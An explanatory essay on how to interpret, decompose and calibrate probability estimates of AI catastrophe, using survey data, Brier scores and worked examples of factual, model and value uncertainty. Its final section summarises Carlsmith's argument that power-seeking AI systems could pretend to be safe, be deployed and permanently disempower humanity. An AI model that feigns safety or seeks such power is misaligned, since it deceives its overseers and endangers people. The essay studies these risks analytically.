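# Separating Uncertainty About Facts, Models and Values in AI Risk Estimates, and Whether Doing So Improves Calibration

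## What a probability of AI catastrophe claims, and what it means for it to be calibrated

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often express them as a single probability, informally called p(doom), that AI will cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable size before a given date. This probability reflects uncertainty about the facts, about the model used to reason from them, and about which outcomes count as a "catastrophe". Some forecasters estimate these separately, hoping to arrive at a better probability. Judging whether this works requires knowing what event the probability refers to and what makes one probability better than another.

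### What the published numbers refer to

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that this was his personal view, not the company's.

A few months earlier, a panel of AI experts gave much lower figures for a different event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe linked to AI in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting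 tournaments) gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

Different definitions don't explain the gap between Hubinger and the panel, and adjusting for them widens it. Almost any course of events that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity within some five-year period, so Hubinger's event is narrower than the panel's. His estimate also covers a shorter period than the panel's, which runs to 2050. Both differences should make his number lower than the panel's 2%, but it is at least five times as high.

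In other cases, different definitions may fully explain why estimates differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined "catastrophe" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. One person could consistently accept both these estimates and the 0.3% estimate for the same year.

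Andrew Lohn, a risk analyst at Georgetown University, suggests in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that imprecise terms cause part of the spread in estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offers evidence of how much the choice of event can matter. In that study, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. The concerned group gave a 20% probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Both groups used the same definition, which covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the researchers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. Changing the event multiplied the sceptics' figure by about eight, but the concerned group's figure was still more than thirty times higher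 than theirs.

Most public estimates are defined less carefully than this. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say p(doom) typically refers to the probability of human extinction within the 21st century. They define existential risk more broadly, to include futures where people survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse state.

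The events and dates attached to estimates also change as people report them. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his 25% as the chance of human extinction. Hubinger's "next decade" became "by 2030" in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and "this decade" in the summary at the head of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The change matters because a 10% risk spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026 would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. Some estimates have no date at all. Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman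 Yampolskiy, at 99%, but gives no time frame for either estimate.

### Credence and conditional probability

These people are reporting credences, not frequencies calculated from past extinctions. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.2 regards 20 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. That person may have no formula behind the 0.2. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton therefore did not contradict himself when he put the risk at 10% to 20% and also told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports.

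Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that people trust published probabilities because most come from some grounded method, and that they extend this trust to probabilities of extinction from AI, which don't warrant it. They don't object to quantitative forecasting in general. Their argument bears on how much weight others should give a person's credence about extinction, and doesn't rule out having one.

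Lohn has a different complaint, that a single probability leaves out how much is still unknown. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star. But you can be sure of only one starred face, and there could be as many as four. Lohn therefore wants experts to report how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against, as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is.

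The die also serves to introduce conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. For a claim A and a condition B,

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

The die has a 1/2 chance of landing on a face you have seen, and a 1/6 chance of landing on a starred face you have seen. So if it lands on a face you have seen, the chance of a star is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

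Many estimates of AI risk are conditional in this way, and a reader who drops the condition misreads them. Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom) from the chance of extinction given the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In the 2026 expert survey, the median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. It was 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

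The law of total probability turns conditional credences into an unconditional one. It takes the probability of A under each condition and averages these, weighting each by how likely the condition is:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$$

Suppose that one forecaster accepts the 2% and the 10%, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a probability of 0.4. The forecaster's overall credence should then be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or 5.2%. (This is close to the 5% that the median expert gave without any condition, but one should not read much into that. The law binds one person's credences. Medians across a group need not obey it, since a different person may sit at the median of each question.)

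Applying the law to the die clarifies Lohn's complaint. Call your credence that an unseen face has a star *q*. The chance of rolling a star is then 1/6 from the faces you have seen plus *q*/2 from the others. This gives 1/6 if *q* is 0 and 4/6 if *q* is 1, and you get 1/3 by assuming that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Suppose you have inspected every face of a second die and found stars on exactly two. The chance of a star is again 1/3, but only the first die's figure depends on a guess about *q*, and someone who hears only "one third" cannot tell which die it describes. Lohn concludes that analysts need tools other than probability. One could also draw the more modest conclusion that they should keep the probability and state the parts that went into it.

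### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters could earn the trust that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing by testing their forecasts against events. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock held vague experts to account by tying each forecast to an objective event, setting a deadline, and waiting. Anyone who does this for many forecasts can check their calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 20% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% probability come true.

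The Brier score is the usual measure of overall forecast accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 10% forecast has a squared error of 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event scores 0.25 whatever happens.

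The score mixes several things, and one can separate them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, do this by sorting forecasts into groups of similar probability. In a slightly shorter notation than theirs, with C for calibration, R for refinement and U for uncertainty:

$$\text{Brier score} = C - R + U$$

$$C = \sum_k w_k (f_k - h_k)^2, \qquad R = \sum_k w_k (h_k - b)^2, \qquad U = b(1 - b)$$

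Here w_k is the fraction of all forecasts that fall in group k, f_k is the average forecast in that group, h_k is the share of its events that happened, and b is the base rate, the share of all events that happened. The equation is exact when all forecasts within a group are the same, and otherwise approximate. The calibration term is the average squared gap between f_k and h_k, weighted by w_k, so smaller is better. The refinement term grows as the forecaster better separates events that happen from events that don't, and it lowers the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

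If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 10% probability and 10 of them happen, the observed share is 0.20 and the calibration term for the group is (0.10 − 0.20)², or 0.01. If these are the forecaster's only forecasts, the refinement term is zero, because the group's observed share is also the base rate. The uncertainty term is 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same score. The ten events that happened contribute 0.81 each and the forty that didn't contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 8.5, and 8.5 / 50 = 0.17.

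If the forecaster had said 20% each time, calibration would have been perfect and the score would have been 0.16, which is hardly an improvement. The forecasts would still give nobody a reason to worry about one event more than another. A second forecaster, who gives 40% to 25 of the events, including all ten that happen, and 0% to the other 25, is also perfectly calibrated but has a refinement of 0.04 and a score of 0.12. A forecaster can therefore be calibrated but uninformative, so good calibration alone is a weaker reason to rely on someone's forecasts than it sounds.

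Bosse and colleagues had language models forecast 1,499 questions about current affairs. About 29% turned out "yes", which makes the uncertainty term about 0.207. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a calibration term of 0.018 and a refinement term of 0.076, for a Brier score of 0.149. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated, at 0.015, but scored worse overall, at 0.155, because its refinement term was only 0.067. Answering 29% to every question would have given near-perfect calibration and a score of about 0.207, worse than that of any model in the comparison.

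### Why one event cannot settle it

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. For one question, we observe "only a single draw," as Bosse and colleagues put it. The event happens or it doesn't, and either outcome is consistent with any forecast other than 0% or 100%.

The concerned group gave a 20% probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If the century ends without one, that outcome will favour the sceptics' estimate by a factor of only 1.25 (0.9988 / 0.80). Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would then, after more than seventy years, put about 56% on the lower one. Human extinction would be much stronger evidence, but nobody would be left to use it. Harford makes the same point, writing that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

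Chance matters less with more questions, but its effect shrinks slowly. If n independent questions each have a true rate p, the observed share of events has a standard error (the typical size of its chance deviation from p) of √(p(1−p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many questions. At a true rate of 10%, 100 questions give a standard error of 3 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see anywhere from 4 to 16 of the events happen. In the example of 50 events, ten or more would happen by chance about one time in forty even if 10% were the right forecast for each, so the result is a fair reason to suspect miscalibration but doesn't prove it.

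Small probabilities are even harder to check. Estimating a rate of 1% with the same relative precision that 100 questions give at 10% takes about 1,100 questions. For a rate of 0.12%, the sceptics' figure, it takes more than 9,000. These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, which they often are not. Of the questions that Bosse and colleagues used, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, where a single event could settle many at once. Correlated questions like these provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

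## Uncertainty about facts, models and values, and how they combine into one number

No one can test a forecast of human extinction by waiting for the outcome, so deciding how far to trust one means examining the reasoning behind it. The forecaster may have been unsure of the facts, of the model used to draw a conclusion from them, or of the values that determine whether an outcome is a catastrophe.

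In his 1954 book on decision theory, the statistician Leonard Savage described a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is rotten. Suppose the cook has heard that rotten eggs float and plans to test the sixth in water. Before the test, the cook doesn't know whether the egg will float, which is a doubt about a fact. The cook may also doubt the rule, which is a doubt about a model. Eggs float because air gets in as they age, and an old egg isn't always rotten. If the egg turns out to be stale but safe, the cook may not know whether that is bad enough to count as spoiling the omelette, which is a doubt about values that no further test of the egg would settle.

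Empirical uncertainty is doubt about facts and outcomes, assuming a given model is adequate. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the theory or structure used to reason from the facts is adequate. Normative uncertainty is doubt about values, including which outcomes would count as catastrophic.

A model in this sense does not have to contain equations. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) counts a simple diagram of boxes and lines as a model. A forecaster is also using a model when they argue that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

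In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) call a model adequate if it can predict the relevant features of a system as precisely as the question requires. Newton's mechanics is strictly speaking false, but it is adequate for many purposes, though not for calculating the orbitals of electrons. A climate model that gets only global temperature right may be adequate for some questions, but not for predicting how future generations will fare, because that depends on local temperature and rainfall. We therefore can't judge whether a model of AI risk is adequate until we specify the question it has to answer.

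### Where the distinctions come from

Morgan and Henrion (1990), in *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty*, list the many things that people call uncertainty, including all three kinds. People can be unsure about a quantity, such as the slope of a straight line that relates the dose of a chemical to the harm it does. They can also be unsure about the structure of the model, for example whether that relation is a straight line at all. And they can be unsure about their own preferences. Other entries fit none of the three neatly, such as disagreement between sources (what was the Soviet defence budget in 1987?) and imprecise language (what does it mean for a river to be "wide"?).

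Walker and colleagues wrote for analysts who use models to advise governments. They sort each uncertainty by where in the analysis it lies, how severe it is, and whether it comes from ignorance or from variation in the thing being modelled. These places include the model's structure, its parameters (the constants in its equations), its inputs, and the choice of what to leave out. They leave uncertainty about how to value the outcomes to the policymaker and cover only the modeller's uncertainty. The National Research Council's *Review of the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's Synthesis and Assessment Product* (2007) likewise recommends separate categories for observable quantities, models and parameters, but none for values.

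This division of labour is sensible for a modeller, who can predict the height of a flood and leave a minister to decide how bad it would be. Someone who gives a probability of "existential catastrophe" can't leave the value judgements to others in the same way, because deciding which outcomes count as a catastrophe already requires judging how bad they are.

In Savage's version of decision theory, a person facing a choice assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility (a measure of how good or bad something is) to each consequence. Many economists have treated the utilities as known, leaving only the state of the world uncertain. But a person can know exactly what would happen and still not know how good or bad it would be, so some decision theorists treat this normative uncertainty as a separate kind of uncertainty.

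The terminology never settled. Walker and colleagues proposed theirs because different analysts were using one word for different things and different words for one thing. Three years later a reply came from Norton and Brown (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*

### Chance and ignorance

Engineers and statisticians often divide uncertainty another way, into aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is due to chance or natural variation, and epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge. Walker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. Even if you know the coin is fair, you can't predict the next throw, and this uncertainty is aleatory. If the coin may be biased, you also don't know how often it lands heads, and this uncertainty is epistemic. You could reduce the epistemic uncertainty by throwing the coin a thousand times, but the next throw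 would still be a matter of chance.

It is tempting to match this division to the other one, with chance on the side of facts and ignorance on the side of models. But doubts about facts, models and values can each come from either source:

| Doubt about | Due to chance | Due to ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether a safeguard that fails one time in a hundred fails on the day it matters | How often the safeguard fails |
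| Models | Whether one company or several will lead in AI, if that depends on accidents still to come and each case needs a different model | Whether good behaviour in tests is a guide to behaviour in use |
| Values | Which values people will hold in 2100, if theirs are the ones that matter | Whether a world where people live well under permanent AI rule is a catastrophe |

Uncertainty about facts can easily come from chance and ignorance at once. Uncertainty about models and values comes mostly from ignorance, so their entries under "chance" are less typical.

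What counts as chance also depends on the model. How a coin lands is chance in a model that leaves out the speed of the thumb, but if the model includes the speed and the spin, much of the same uncertainty becomes ignorance about how hard the person flicked it. Walker and colleagues accept that the line between chance and ignorance is often hard to draw, and that people sometimes draw it where it is convenient.

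*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the uncertainty about AI risk as largely epistemic, citing the lack of historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the systems, and the way developers make AI models, by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data instead of assembling parts that someone designed. Touzet and colleagues expect this uncertainty to last as long as developers build AI this way. So although epistemic uncertainty is often described as the kind that research can reduce, that doesn't mean anyone will reduce it in time for a decision.

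### Hard cases

Model uncertainty is logically a kind of empirical uncertainty about fairly general facts, because whether a model is adequate is itself a fact about the world. If floating is a poor sign of rottenness, that is a fact about eggs. The two are still worth separating because they play different roles in reasoning. A cook who uses the floating rule holds it fixed while working out how likely the egg is to be rotten. That calculation includes the cook's doubt about whether the egg will float, but doubt about the rule is doubt about whether to rely on the calculation at all.

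The same proposition can therefore fall into different categories depending on how it is used. Someone who predicts accidents from test results assumes, as part of a model, that AI systems which behave well in tests will behave well in use. A researcher who compares test results with later behaviour treats that claim as an empirical question. Two people can label the same doubt differently without disagreeing, and this does no harm as long as each counts the doubt once. The danger is that a forecaster counts it twice, for example by widening the range for an input out of fear that the model is wrong and then lowering their credence in the model for the same reason.

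Ord and colleagues find the usual split between models and parameters too crude because it leaves out failures of the background theory and arithmetic errors. Both count as model uncertainty as defined above if "structure" covers every step from the facts to the conclusion, including the calculations.

People who seem to disagree about a parameter may also disagree about the structure of the model. Suppose two toxicologists agree that 100 units of a chemical make 10% of people ill. One thinks that harm is proportional to dose, so one unit makes 0.1% of people ill. The other thinks that the body clears small doses completely, so one unit makes nobody ill. If surveyed about the slope at low doses, they will answer "0.1% per unit" and "zero", and will seem to disagree about a number. More measurements at 100 units would not narrow the disagreement, because they already agree about what happens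 at that dose.

The same thing could happen in a survey that asks how much AI will speed up AI research. Suppose one expert says twofold and another says twentyfold. The first may believe that each advance makes the next one harder to find, and the second that each advance makes the next one easier. An analyst who treats the answers as two noisy readings of one quantity might settle on something like tenfold, which neither expert believes. The analyst would do better to ask each expert what else they would expect to see if they were right.

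The border between structure and parameters isn't fixed, since a modeller can turn structure into parameters by building a more general model. If the toxicologists' model includes a threshold dose below which there is no harm, the question of whether harm is proportional to dose becomes the question of whether the threshold is zero. According to Walker and colleagues, a model with few parameters may fit reality badly, so that doubt about its structure dominates, while a model with many may fit the existing data very well even though the data leave several parameters almost undetermined. Adding parameters can therefore move the doubt from the structure to the parameters, and may make the predictions less certain than before.

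Whether an outcome is a "catastrophe" can be a question of fact or partly one of values, depending on the definition. The expert panel's 2026 survey asked about a death toll, so counting the dead would settle whether the world had reached it. Growiec and Prettner's broader definition also includes futures that people survive but that are drastically worse. Two people could agree on every detail of such a future and still disagree about whether it was drastically worse, because their values differ.

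Some doubts of this sort are about language or facts rather than values. A person who doesn't know what a survey means by "catastrophe" has a doubt about language, like the doubt about the wide river, and a definition would remove it. A person who doesn't know whether people under AI rule would still choose their own work and friends has a doubt about facts. A person has normative uncertainty when they know the definition and the facts but still can't say how much it matters that people should govern themselves.

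Researchers can keep that doubt out of a forecast by asking only about events, as the panel's survey did. But people still face it when they choose which event to ask about and when they decide how much to spend on preventing it.

### The combining formula

A forecaster who has all three kinds of uncertainty can still arrive at one credence. The law of total probability applies as before, except that each condition is now a pair, made up of a model m and a value view v:

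$$P(A) = \sum_{m,v} P(m,v)\,P(A \mid m,v)$$

P(m,v) is the credence that m is the adequate model and v is the right view of which outcomes are catastrophic. P(A | m,v) is the probability of the claim if both are so. The value view fixes which outcomes would make the claim true, and the model gives those outcomes a probability. Normative uncertainty therefore enters through the weights on the value views, model uncertainty through the weights on the models, and empirical uncertainty through the probabilities within each pair. (Ord and colleagues use a version with only two conditions, that an argument is sound and that it isn't.)

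Take an invented forecaster who considers two models. In the runaway model, AI systems improve faster than people can correct them, and there is a 0.30 chance that AI takes lasting control of the world. In the gradual model, people find and fix most failures in time, and the chance is 0.01. The forecaster has a credence of 0.4 in the runaway model and 0.6 in the gradual one. Whichever model is right, the forecaster also has a credence of 0.8 that lasting control by AI would be an existential catastrophe, and counts nothing else as one. This gives four pairs:

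| Model | Is lasting AI control a catastrophe? | Credence in the pair | Chance of catastrophe given the pair | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | Yes | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.0960 |
| Runaway | No | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual | Yes | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.0048 |
| Gradual | No | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.1008, so the forecaster's credence in an AI-caused existential catastrophe is about 0.101. One row contributes about 95% of that. Doubling the chance of AI control in the gradual model would raise the total by only half a percentage point, so refining that figure would mostly be a waste of time.

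A second forecaster might share the credence of 0.8 about values but be certain of a single model in which the chance of lasting control is 0.126. This forecaster's total is also 0.1008, so, as with the two dice, the total alone doesn't show how the two forecasters differ. If new evidence showed that the gradual model was right, the first forecaster's total would drop to 0.008. The second would have no consistent way to respond, having already ruled that model out.

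The example assumes that the value judgement doesn't depend on the model. This may well be wrong, because "lasting control" could look quite different in the two models: people might hand over power willingly in one, and AI might seize it in the other. The overall credence of 0.8 would then be an average of two different credences. If all of the forecaster's doubt about values were about the runaway model, so that lasting control had an even chance of being a catastrophe there and was certain to be one in the gradual model, the total would be 0.066. If all of the doubt were about the gradual model, the total would be 0.124. The separate credences in models and in values are the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't just state those and multiply them.

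The formula also requires that the models don't overlap and that together they cover every possibility. Two models that are both adequate for a question and give about the same answer can count as one, which deals with most overlap. Covering every possibility is harder because, as Walker and colleagues note, it's possible that none of the proposed models adequately describes the real system. A forecaster can allow for this by adding that possibility as a catch-all hypothesis. If the forecaster in the example gives the catch-all a credence of 0.1 and scales down the credences in the two models to make room, the total can be anywhere from 0.091 to 0.171, depending on how likely AI control is if the catch-all is true.

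Some researchers think that people shouldn't put probabilities on models at all. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel class doubt about model structure among the uncertainties that nobody can treat with probabilities, along with cases where experts can't agree on the probabilities. A forecaster who accepts this can still report the conditional results, which are a 0.24 chance of catastrophe in the runaway model and a 0.008 chance in the gradual one. But they can't report a single figure between them, because anyone who states a single p(doom) has weighted the models, deliberately or not. A compromise is to give a range of weights. If the credence in the runaway model could reasonably be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the overall credence runs from 0.054 to 0.147. The objection therefore seems to be a good reason to distrust the second decimal place of an overall estimate, and sometimes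 the first.

### How much of the uncertainty is of each kind

One way to measure how much each of the three kinds of uncertainty contributes to the combined number is to split the variance. Let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a person with credence p, the variance of Y is p(1 − p), which is 0.0906 when p is 0.1008. This is also the Brier score that the person should expect on the claim, given their own credences. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, use the term "subjective risk" for this sort of expected penalty, which a person or program calculates from its own beliefs, not from the true frequencies.

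The law of total variance divides the total into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid m,v)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid m,v])$$

The first term measures empirical uncertainty, which is the average uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew which model and value view were right. In the example it is 0.32 × 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0720, which is 79% of the total. The second term measures how much the probability varies across pairs of model and value view. It is 0.0187, or 21% of the total.

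How the 21% divides between models and values depends on which question the forecaster settles first. If the forecaster first learns which model is right, the probability of catastrophe moves from 0.101 to either 0.24 or 0.008. The variance between those two results is 14% of the total, and values account for another 6%. If the forecaster settles the question about values first, the probability moves to either 0.126 or 0. That accounts for only 3% of the total, and the model accounts for 18%.

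The shares change because the model and the values multiply each other. The choice of model moves the probability from 0.01 to 0.30 if lasting AI control would be a catastrophe, but makes no difference if it wouldn't. So 3.6% of the total variance exists only because both questions are open. It counts toward whichever question the forecaster settles later, and no part of it belongs to the model or the values alone.

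Putting the facts at the front of the queue changes the picture even more. Suppose the forecaster could learn at the outset whether AI does take lasting control. That would account for 78% of the variance, values would account for the other 22%, and the model would get nothing, because nobody needs a model to predict what they already know. The three orders give these shares, rounded to whole numbers:

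| Order in which the forecaster settles the questions | Facts | Model | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, values, facts | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Values, model, facts | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Facts, values | 78% | 0% | 22% |

Machine learning researchers often measure uncertainty using entropy, the average amount of information needed to settle a question, instead of variance. Measured this way, the uncertainty in the example is 68% from facts, 24% from the model and 8% from values, taking the model before the values. Alamri and colleagues show that such measures follow from the penalty chosen for wrong forecasts, with squared error leading to variance and a logarithmic penalty leading to entropy. They conclude that the measures can give different answers without contradicting one another.

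The 79% doesn't mean that most research should go to the facts, partly because it includes both chance and ignorance. If the 0.30 in the runaway model reflects events that nobody can foresee, no research will reduce that uncertainty before the outcome, but if it reflects ignorance of how well present safeguards work, tests might reduce it a good deal. Alamri and colleagues note that many people in machine learning interpret the corresponding term as aleatoric (their spelling of aleatory) and irreducible, but here the same arithmetic doesn't show whether the uncertainty can be reduced.

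The empirical share is also almost always high when the event is unlikely. If each model's chance of AI control were a tenth as large (0.03 and 0.001), the models would still disagree by a factor of thirty, but the empirical share would be 98%. Even if we know that an event has a 1% chance, whether it happens is still uncertain, and for rare events that uncertainty accounts for almost all of the variance.

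How far the answer to a question would move the credence is a better measure of the question's practical importance than its share of the variance. Learning which model is right would move the forecaster's credence to 0.24 or to 0.008, and those two figures might well justify different policies. The choice of model is therefore a crux (a sub-question whose answer would change a person's conclusion or narrow a disagreement), even though it may account for only 14% of the variance.

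Research doesn't always reduce uncertainty, either. Walker and colleagues point out that new knowledge can reveal unsuspected complications, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes the same point about better information. In the example, uncertainty can grow even without such surprises. If researchers prove the runaway model right, the forecaster's credence rises to 0.24 and the variance doubles, from 0.091 to 0.182. If they prove the gradual model right, the variance falls to 0.008. Weighted by the forecaster's credences, the average of the two variances is 0.078, which is lower than before. A consistent forecaster can't expect learning which of the listed models is right to increase uncertainty on average, but may well end up more uncertain. If researchers find a model that was never on the list, even the average isn't guaranteed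 not to rise.

### Why recombining adds nothing by itself

The combining formula is an identity, so it holds for any credences that obey the laws of probability. If the forecaster in the example had said "about 10%" without writing anything down, and had consistent credences, splitting the 10% into its parts and recombining them would give 10% again. The forecast would be no more accurate, and a hundred such forecasts would be no better calibrated.

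Breaking an estimate into parts can therefore improve calibration only by changing the inputs. People may estimate the parts better than the whole, and the process may reduce noise in their judgements or bring in new information.

Breaking a question into parts can improve an estimate when someone knows more about one part than about the whole. An engineer may have a good idea of how often a certain safeguard fails but no sense of the chance that AI takes lasting control of the world. A breakdown lets the engineer use that knowledge. It may not improve the estimate, though, because other parts may be harder to judge than the whole. For example, few people have practice assigning a credence to a model.

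How much breaking the question down reduces noise depends on whether the errors in the parts are independent. Suppose the forecaster's estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points for the chance of AI control in the runaway model, half a point for the chance in the gradual model, and 10 points each for the credence in the runaway model and the credence about values. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined figure is typically off by about 3 points. If the forecaster is pessimistic by temperament and all four estimates are too high by those amounts, the result is 16.4% instead of 10.1%. If all four are too low, it is 5.5%. Breaking the question down would therefore help a forecaster whose direct answers vary by 5 points from day to day for no good reason, but it wouldn't correct pessimism that affects every part.

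Breaking down an estimate can lead a forecaster to new information. A forecaster who has to list models may remember one they had forgotten, or look up how often similar arguments have failed. Any gain then comes from that information, and a forecaster who found it without a breakdown would gain as much.

Most people's credences are not perfectly consistent. A forecaster may say 5% when asked directly, and then give answers about models and values that combine to 10.1%. At least one of these numbers has to change, but the formula doesn't determine which. Someone who always keeps the combined figure is assuming that people estimate the parts more accurately than the whole, which experiments can test.

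Multiplying well-calibrated probabilities can produce poorly calibrated ones. Suppose someone forecasts whether companies will release each of many planned products this year, and whether each product, if released, will sell a million copies. The forecaster gives every product a 50% chance of release, and half of them are released. For sales, the forecaster gives half of the products an 80% chance and the rest a 20% chance, and both figures match what happens among the products released. Each set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated. But companies tend to release the products that will sell. Suppose they release 70% of the products given an 80% chance of selling a million copies, and 30% of the others. Multiplying the forecasts gives the first group a 40% chance of being released and selling a million copies, but 56% of them do. It gives the others a 10% chance, but only 6% do. To avoid this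 error, the forecaster would have had to use what they knew about sales when estimating the chance of release.

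## Estimating uncertainty about facts: conditional premises and ranges of inputs

Of the three kinds of doubt, doubt about facts is the easiest to split up, because most events have to pass through several stages before they happen. A forecaster can estimate how likely each stage is on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply the estimates:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

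When the stages are steps in an argument, each one is a premise. The rule holds no matter how strongly the stages depend on each other, as long as the forecaster assumes the earlier ones are true when estimating the later ones.

### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this rule to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from people by 2070. His estimate is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to work out what more power would let them do.

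| | Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
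| 5 | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. He is unsure of the second mostly because planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful, in which case collections of specialised systems could do the work instead.

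He finds the third premise much harder to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in an unintended way under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and training hard against any power-seeking they can observe might help a lot. A dangerous system also has to look good enough to deploy. It might do so by pretending to be safe, but developers will probably be watching for this.

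Carlsmith thinks that assuming the first three premises makes the fourth much more probable, because they describe a world where dangerous systems are tempting to use and safe ones are much harder to build. Without those assumptions, one might expect a low probability, since a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and companies have every reason to avoid a mistake of that size.

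Even then, he doesn't think all of humanity would necessarily lose power. People have pulled back from technologies before, as when nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. The 95% on the last premise is largely a value judgement.

An appendix gives a shorter version with three premises. There, the probability that safe systems are much harder to build is 35% instead of 40%, because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives. By the law of total probability, 0.35 = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15. So if he meant these figures exactly, he thinks the premise is only 15% likely when incentives are weak.

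In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10% but left the six numbers unchanged. Raising the first premise to 100% would have increased the product to only 7.9%, and raising the first two to 100% would have increased it to only 9.9%. He must therefore have become more worried about at least one of the later premises, or about catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

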